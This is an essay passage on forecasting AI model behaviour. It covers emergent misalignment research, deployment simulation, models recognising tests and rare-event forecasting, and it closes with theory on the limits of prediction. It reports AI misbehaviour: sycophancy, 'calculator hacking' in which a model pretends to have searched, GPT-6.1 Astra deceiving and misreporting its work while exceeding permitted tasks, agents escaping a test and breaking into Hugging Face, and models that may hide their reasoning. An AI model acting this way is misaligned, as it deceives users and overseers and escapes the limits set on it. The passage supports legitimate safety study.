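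Other researchers have since produced the effect with many kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned in medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. The data need not be malicious. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on toilet humour, and classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, compared with the 4.0% another team had got from deliberately bad code. Either training on harmless oddities can also make a model misbehave, or the usual test counts some changes that aren't misalignment.

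To measure the effect more carefully, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They scored each change with essentially the same formula as the earlier one for skill. A model that misbehaved in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards scores 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points.

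| Model | Average over eight behaviours | Deception alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The models differ greatly, and Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation to size (the last number in each name is the number of weights in billions). Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because the fine-tuning method reached fewer of its parts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), by contrast, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and a strong correlation with size. These results are hard to reconcile with the effect in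 Ministral, which has only 14 billion weights, though the two teams measured it differently.

Even the original method, training on insecure code, doesn't reliably have the same effect on other models. On the eight questions that Betley's team had used, it produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models in the table, although it did make them more discriminatory. Someone who predicted these models' behaviour from the GPT-4o results would have been wrong about most of it.

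Researchers disagree about the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a pattern of internal activity that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made the original model misaligned. On this account, fine-tuning brings out a malicious character that the model had already learned from human writing. Others attribute the effect to the intentions that the training examples imply, or to the way training proceeds. Domingues and colleagues point out that each account rests on different data and models, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

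### Forecasting the effect from the training data

An explanation would be more useful to builders if it let them predict the effect before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question asks a forecaster whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set will make a certain misbehaviour clearly more common.

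One of their measures is how often a forecaster gives the higher probability to the right case when fine-tuning increased the misbehaviour in one case and not in another. Guessing would score 50%. Seventeen leading AI models, reading samples of the data, scored between 48% and 65%. Models forecasting the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 45%. That is no sign of privileged access, though most of these models were also less capable than the other forecasters.

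Chen and colleagues did much better by splitting up the problem. They had an AI model investigate each data set and rate how strongly it pushed towards the specific misbehaviour in question and towards misbehaviour of any kind. To these two ratings they added how often the specific misbehaviour had appeared in other models' training runs and how often the target model already showed it. A simple statistical formula combined the four numbers and scored 80% on new data sets and on models stronger than any used to fit it. On a version of the test where half the answers were "yes", it was right 69.7% of the time, a skill of 0.39.

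Most of this accuracy came from reading the data. The target's existing tendency, used alone, predicted worse than guessing (41%). An outsider could therefore learn more about what a model would become by studying the training data and the record of other models than by questioning the model beforehand. The test was limited because it measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and used data sets of only 1,000 examples each. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove harmful examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but any benefit in open conversation was too small to establish.

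Developers can also watch for the effect during training. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually master the narrow task before they become misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

### Running an exact copy

Once a model exists, its developers can run an exact copy and see what it does. The copy has every quirk of the original, including those that no theory covers. But running it produces only samples of behaviour, and many different rules can fit the same samples.

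OpenAI has tried to make the samples as much like real use as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted several kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

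When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, covered only some of these cases. On those, the tests got the direction right 54% of the time and the simulation 92%. The simulation's estimates of the rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but many rates hardly change from one model to the next, so assuming no change is a strong baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that baseline in 11 of 20 categories but not on average.

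The largest error concerned a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and acts as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. The observer and target had the same weights, but the simulation's software differed from the software users had, which caused most of the error. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the worst error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5 instead of 21.

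A model's surroundings are harder to simulate when it acts as well as talks. Testing whether a chatbot will empty a savings account, for example, would put real money at risk if the account were real. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the replies that real software would give, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then showed a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitator the original code, records of past replies and other help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

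### Models that recognise a test

A copy may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. For every traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, often made the tests easy to recognise. In tests of alignment, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in ordinary use. Its rates in the simulated conversations were close to those in real ones.

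Builders may be able to observe an unreleased model only in tests, which makes its behaviour elsewhere hard to predict. Someone who saw a friend only at job interviews would have the same difficulty, but people can usually see their friends in other settings. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The evaluation group METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

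### Estimating what nobody has yet seen

Realistic tests still miss rare behaviour. Suppose the bill-paying chatbot handles 1,000 test accounts and never empties the savings. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests (0.997<sup>1000</sup>). Among a million owners, that rate would mean 3,000 emptied accounts. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

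Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small sample by measuring near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply if someone asked it again, so they estimate the probability that each request would produce the bad answer, even if it hasn't done so yet. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Under fairly general conditions, statistical theory suggests a power law:

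−ln(highest probability among *n* requests) ≈ *K* × *n*<sup>−*β*</sup>

This has the same shape as the scaling law for loss, with a floor of zero. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.03% chance of producing the bad answer, so −ln *p* is about 8. For the riskiest of 1,000 requests, the chance is 1.8% and −ln *p* is 4. If −ln *p* halves with every tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2 for 10,000 requests and 1 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would produce the bad answer 37% of the time, although the developers had seen nothing above 1.8%.

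Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% were. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample did so 72% of the time. They also predicted how strongly the worst of many sets of operating instructions would push Claude towards answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method.

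A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as close whether the true figure was 0.1% or 10%. The method also assumes that the requests in the test resemble those after release, so its forecasts don't account for attackers who change their approach. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousand times the size of the original sample, while popular chatbots receive billions of requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability for a single request by sampling states of the model's internal activity, and those estimates could be used in forecasts like these.

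### Surprises in practice

Developers could have foreseen some of the behaviour that has embarrassed them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it very sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

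The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but users would be expected to like a chatbot that flatters them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

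OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. Even without a theory of neural networks, people could suspect that rewarding approval might produce flattery. It would have been harder to predict that this particular combination of changes would make the model sycophantic, but a test of the finished model could have shown that it had.

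Calculator hacking was less obvious. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues count it as the only significant new form of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT across the releases they studied. Researchers already knew that models find ways to earn rewards without doing the work, but they had no particular reason to check whether a model was doing sums in a web browser. Williams and colleagues later ran their simulation on GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release, so researchers could have found this unforeseen form by reading enough realistic samples. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had started using the method before releases.

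Testing found safety problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI hasn't identified.

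OpenAI had foreseen this kind of behaviour well enough to have tests for it, but its developers apparently hadn't foreseen that this round of training would make it worse, since they had planned a launch. The model's greater persistence is a plausible cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between persistence and staying within limits. A chatbot that tries harder to pay every bill may also be more likely to use an account that its owner never mentioned. This explanation is a guess, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports Jain as saying that OpenAI would still have to investigate the cause.

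Of these surprises, emergent misalignment comes closest to a behaviour that builders could not have foreseen, because few would think to ask a model about human extinction after training it on bad code. It was unexpected in 2025, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it is partly predictable now that researchers know what to look for.

### Looking inside before the behaviour appears

Builders can also read a model's internal activity in more detail than anyone can read a friend's. So far this has helped them explain behaviour more than forecast it. Researchers found the "toxic persona" pattern by studying a model that had already become misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) likewise compared four models before and after fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning had strengthened patterns related to sarcasm,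 deception and manipulation. The paper traced these patterns to web pages about villains and domination.

Builders can use these explanations to predict how changing a pattern inside a model will affect its behaviour. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened single patterns in well-behaved models, up to 62% of the answers became misaligned. Adjusting those patterns in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude worked similarly. To predict what a model will do when left alone, builders also need to know when training or a user's request will activate the pattern.

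Early evidence suggests that a model's internals can help with that too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions before fine-tuning, and used it to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe another method, by Mengru Wang and colleagues, that averages a model's internal response to a proposed data set and adds the result to its activity while it answers questions. Developers can then see roughly how the data might change the model without training on it.

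These new methods need access to the weights, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models. Chen and colleagues couldn't compare Wang's method with their own because many of their test models were closed. The forecasts that OpenAI has checked against real use came from reading a copy's replies and its written reasoning. Reading the reasoning partly substitutes for examining the model's internals, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave important steps out of it or learn to hide their intentions.

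## Are some minds unpredictable to every observer?

OpenAI could have avoided some of its surprises with more realistic tests, but other obstacles to prediction would remain however careful the observer was. Predicting the target's behaviour may take too much calculation, the target may be trying to outguess the observer, or it may learn the observer's prediction and do the opposite. If one of these obstacles made a mind unpredictable to every observer, even an exact copy of that mind would fail to predict it.

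### Turing's thousand-unit program

In his 1950 paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these results to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried.

Turing was responding to the argument that people can't be machines because no complete set of rules governs their behaviour. He said that not having found such rules doesn't prove there aren't any. If observation could always uncover them, a thousand years or so of watching a program he had written should be enough to predict its behaviour, and he thought it wouldn't be.

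At two seconds a reply, a thousand years would yield about 16 billion replies, which cover roughly one in 630,000 of the possible sixteen-figure numbers. But the main difficulty is the number of programs that would have to be checked. If each of the 1,000 units of storage holds one binary digit, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible programs, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, and no computer could ever check so many. Lack of information is a lesser difficulty, because a single reply could rule out all but about one in 10<sup>16</sup> of the programs, so 19 replies might in principle be enough to identify the right one.

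To predict the replies, an observer needs the program, and anyone with a listing of it could run it. Turing pointed out that any digital computer can mimic any other if it has enough storage and speed and the right instructions, so the observer's machine wouldn't need the same design. Without the listing, a second Manchester computer would be no better at predicting the replies than any other machine, even though it shares the target's architecture.

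### No general test and no shortcut

Even with a program's full code, an observer can't answer every question about it. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program it is given will eventually stop. Henry Rice published a much broader result in 1953, covering any question about what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no program can answer such a question correctly in all cases.

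Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever withdraw money from a savings account. For any program *P*, she could write a new one that runs *P* with *P*'s own withdrawals disabled, then withdraws £1 if *P* finishes. By checking the new program, she would learn whether *P* ever finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every *P*, so the checker can't exist.

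Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker that was right about most of the programs people use and answered "don't know" about the rest would still be very useful. The proof also relies on programs that may run forever. A chatbot that has to stop after 10,000 tokens always finishes, so an observer with a copy, the same input and the same random numbers can find out what it will say by running the copy.

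There may be processes whose results nobody can work out with much less effort than going through every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible. By contrast, one of Turing's examples, a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second, is easily reducible. Dividing a million by three leaves a remainder of 1, so after a million seconds the wheel will be one click on from where it started.

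Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells that all change colour together. Each cell's next colour depends on whether its left neighbour is black and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If exactly one of these is true, the cell becomes black. Otherwise it becomes white. Starting from a single black cell, the colours in the middle column soon look random. Nobody knows a much faster way to find the millionth colour in that column than to run the rule, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

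An observer can still predict some things about such a process. In every long run that anyone has computed, about half the cells in Rule 30's middle column are black. Turing gave the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict the exact answer the analyser would give for π. But it could choose between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, an owner who wants to know whether her chatbot will pay the plumber doesn't have to predict the wording of the message it sends him.

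Irreducibility also applies equally to all observers. Resembling the target doesn't spare an observer from going through the steps, but a faster observer can finish them before the target does, even if it is built differently.

### Opponents who predict each other

A mind is harder to predict when it is also predicting its observer. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Beth each choose heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins if the choices match, and Beth wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, each should choose at random with equal probabilities. Neither can foresee the other's next choice, but both can predict the probabilities.

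Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, replace the dollar with treats. If both players choose heads, Beth buys Ann an ice cream, and if both choose tails, Beth buys Ann a milk shake. If Ann chooses heads and Beth tails, Ann buys Beth a cola, and if Ann chooses tails and Beth heads, Ann buys Beth a bag of crisps. They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

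Suppose Beth has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is next. Ann predicts tails and plays tails to match it. But if Beth is good at predicting Ann, she will foresee this and play heads, which makes Ann's prediction wrong. They can't both be right if each predicts a definite choice, because Ann would match Beth's choice and Beth would avoid matching Ann's. For both to predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random.

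A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose that buying either treat costs Beth 1 unit of satisfaction, while crisps are worth 1 to her and a cola 1.3. If she thinks that Ann will play heads with probability *p*, her two options are worth

heads: 1 − 2*p*

tails: 2.3*p* − 1

These are equal only if *p* is exactly 20/43, or about 0.465. On any given day, only finitely many histories could have led up to her prediction, so it can take only finitely many values. If her tastes could be any numbers within a range, the probability that one of those predictions makes her exactly indifferent is zero. She and Ann will therefore almost certainly never choose at random.

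This version of the argument, which James Jordan had used in 1993, assumes that players care only about their current payoff. Foster and Young extended it to players who also care about the future and so have more time to detect patterns in each other's play. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and, in every equilibrium, both players choose each of their actions with some probability. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only her own strategy. Before play starts, the payoffs change by small random amounts, which can take any value within a narrow range. Each player knows her own payoffs but not her opponent's, is perfectly rational, and learns only from the actions both players take.

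Under these conditions, it is practically certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Foster and Young count a player as having learned if the average squared error of her forecasts shrinks towards zero, which allows for occasional bad forecasts. The result holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn.

Both players are perfectly rational, but this similarity doesn't help them predict each other because they don't know each other's tastes. The random amounts are independent, so Beth can't infer Ann's fondness for crisps from her own. Real people's tastes overlap more than that, and real people don't care about tiny differences in value. A player who tossed a coin whenever her options were nearly equal would no longer meet the theorem's conditions.

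Foster and Young note that an outsider may see regularities in the players' average behaviour, so the theorem doesn't make them unpredictable to everyone. If each player expects the other to keep choosing heads as often as before, and responds accordingly, the long-run frequencies in games like matching pennies approach the equilibrium. A spectator could forecast those frequencies without affecting the game, whereas Ann changes what Beth sees when Ann acts on a forecast.

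### Two reasoners who simulate each other

If Ann and Beth were programs with access to each other's code, each could try to predict the other by running the other's code. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that Ann would then simulate Beth simulating Ann, and so on without end. They compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley would expect him to think.

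Limiting the number of steps stops the simulation but doesn't make both predictions right. Suppose a player who takes no steps plays heads. A player who takes one step works out what her opponent would do with no steps and responds to that. A player who takes two steps responds to an opponent who takes one, and so on. Ann and Beth always take the same number of steps.

| Steps | Ann predicts | Beth plays | Beth predicts | Ann plays | Who is right |
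|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Heads | Heads | Beth |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | Heads | Tails | Ann |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | Tails | Tails | Beth |
| 4 | Heads | Heads | Tails | Heads | Ann |

Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each predicts the other's choice by working through her opponent's reasoning, starting from the assumption that she will play heads. Their choices and predictions repeat every four steps. At each step exactly one player predicts correctly, and more thinking only changes which one. Either would win every round if she could reason one step further than her opponent, but players who reason identically stop at the same point. If both won by matching, they would play heads and predict heads at every step, so both would be right.

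Ann and Beth could also try to learn from experience, each starting with a range of strategies the other might be using. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who do this, and who choose the best response to their beliefs, will learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using.

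It is hard to ensure that each player's beliefs include the other's actual strategy. Suppose Ann and Beth each believe that the other is tossing a biased coin, and try to estimate the bias. Each will then almost always play whichever side currently looks better, so neither is tossing a coin, and both have excluded the other's actual strategy from the start. Adding Beth's actual strategy to Ann's beliefs changes Ann's best response, which Beth's beliefs may not include. Correcting Beth's beliefs may then cause the same problem for Ann, and so on.

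### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, avoid the regress with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if it is exactly *p*.

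A program can query the oracle about itself without paradox because the oracle can answer at random when the probability in question is exactly one half. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* were above one half, that probability would be below one half, and the oracle would have to answer no every time. A *q* below one half fails for the opposite reason. Only *q* equal to one half is consistent, since the program then outputs 1 with probability one half.

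The oracle therefore predicts a program that tries to defy it, but only as a probability. Leike and colleagues use the oracle to define a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 paper didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. When their players compete at matching pennies for equal prizes and care little about later rounds, they choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

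This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, because Wyeth and colleagues don't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary amounts, and their oracle can shift the players' beliefs just enough to make two options exactly equal in value.

No computer could serve as a reflective oracle. A computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's answers, but it couldn't determine when a guess was close enough. The oracle shows that two reasoners can consistently predict each other, but it doesn't give them a practical way to do so.

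A player whose choices seem random may still be predictable. Turing noted that we can't normally tell by watching a machine whether it makes random choices, because one that bases its choices on the digits of π looks much the same. Anyone who knew the rule could predict every choice, and so could an exact copy of the machine, because it follows the same rule. If the choices really are random, an observer can know at most their probabilities.

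### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to avoid the regress. Its agents, unlike those in standard theories, include themselves in the world they predict, so they forecast their own actions along with everything else. An agent can then treat what it is about to do as evidence of what similar agents will do. Agents may be similar because they have a common origin, as two copies of one AI model do, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem.

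Their ideal agent considers every universe that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Suppose that it takes 1,000 binary digits to describe the agent. A universe that also contains an unrelated agent of equal complexity needs about 1,000 more, while one that contains a copy needs only a short instruction to use the same description again. The agent therefore starts out thinking that a copy is far more likely than any particular stranger. A standard result in this theory limits a forecaster's total error to an amount proportional to

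ln(1 / *w*)

where *w* is the weight it gave the truth at the start. The more weight it gives to a copy, the less it can go wrong in predicting one.

Meulemans and colleagues also report that, when agents are similar, those that include themselves in their predictions are more accurate on average than those that don't. This gives the advantage claim some mathematical support, but the relevant similarity is how much the agents' programs have in common, which for AI models includes their weights as well as their general design. The researchers prove that a suitable predictor exists mathematically, and they intend it as a standard for real systems, not as a design for one.

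### Doing the opposite of a prediction

An observer who has to tell the target her prediction can fail even if the target isn't competing with her. Suppose she must tell a chatbot whether it will pay the plumber, and the chatbot has instructions to do the opposite of what she says. Either prediction will be wrong. The target doesn't need a complicated mind for this, since a lamp wired to light up whenever someone predicts darkness would also make that prediction wrong. But she can still correctly predict, in a secret note, that the chatbot will refuse if she says "pay".

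Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), argued that keeping a prediction secret from its target isn't enough to ensure that it comes true. A target who wants to defy the prediction, and has the same information and reasoning ability as the observer, could work it out and do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), describe this as a claim that such behaviour is unpredictable in principle. In their summary, the argument applies to a suitable robot as well as to a person, and doesn't depend on chance in physics or on gaps in the observer's knowledge.

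They replied that Scriven had assumed that both sides could have enough time. To predict the target, the observer has to work through the target's reasoning, which includes the target's attempt to work out the prediction. The target, meanwhile, has to finish working through the observer's reasoning before it can do the opposite. If both do this step by step, the observer needs more steps than the target, and the target needs more steps than the observer:

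observer's steps > target's steps

target's steps > observer's steps

For any target, there could be an observer with enough time to predict it, and for any observer, there could be a target with enough time to defy it. It doesn't follow that both can have enough time when they face each other. If the target runs out of time, it must decide in some other way, which the observer can predict.

Lewis and Richardson's reply seems right, so Scriven's argument doesn't describe a mind that is unpredictable to every observer. It does suggest that no observer can predict every mind. If an observer always follows the same procedure, someone could build a target that runs that procedure and does the opposite of what it predicts, provided the target has time to finish. A different observer with more time could still predict that target.

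### Likeness between rivals and between partners

A target has to reproduce the observer's reasoning to defy a secret prediction, which is easier if the two think alike. A shared architecture can therefore make prediction harder in a contest. Suppose two copies of a chatbot are negotiating the price of a used car, one for the buyer and one for the seller. Each can estimate the other's limit by considering what limit it would set in the other's position. But each can also foresee that estimate and bluff. If the chatbot instead faced a human whose reasoning it couldn't reproduce, the human might know less about the chatbot's limit but would be harder to mislead.

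When both sides gain by making the same choice, neither has a reason to avoid being predicted. If the copies must choose between two identical forms without communicating, and the sale goes through only if their choices match, each can predict the other by noticing which form it would choose itself. Two systems with different architectures could also predict each other if they had learned the same convention, such as always using the form on the left.

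Meulemans and colleagues discuss a case that combines both kinds of incentive, in which two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If a copy thinks that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability *s*, it can expect

3*s* if it cooperates

*s* + 4(1 − *s*) if it defects

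Cooperating looks better whenever *s* is above two thirds. Meulemans and colleagues favour this way of reasoning, called evidential decision theory, in which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act brings about, so it should defect, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The two theories differ on what a copy should do, but not on how easy the copy is to predict. Two copies that both follow causal decision theory will both defect, and each can correctly predict that the other will.
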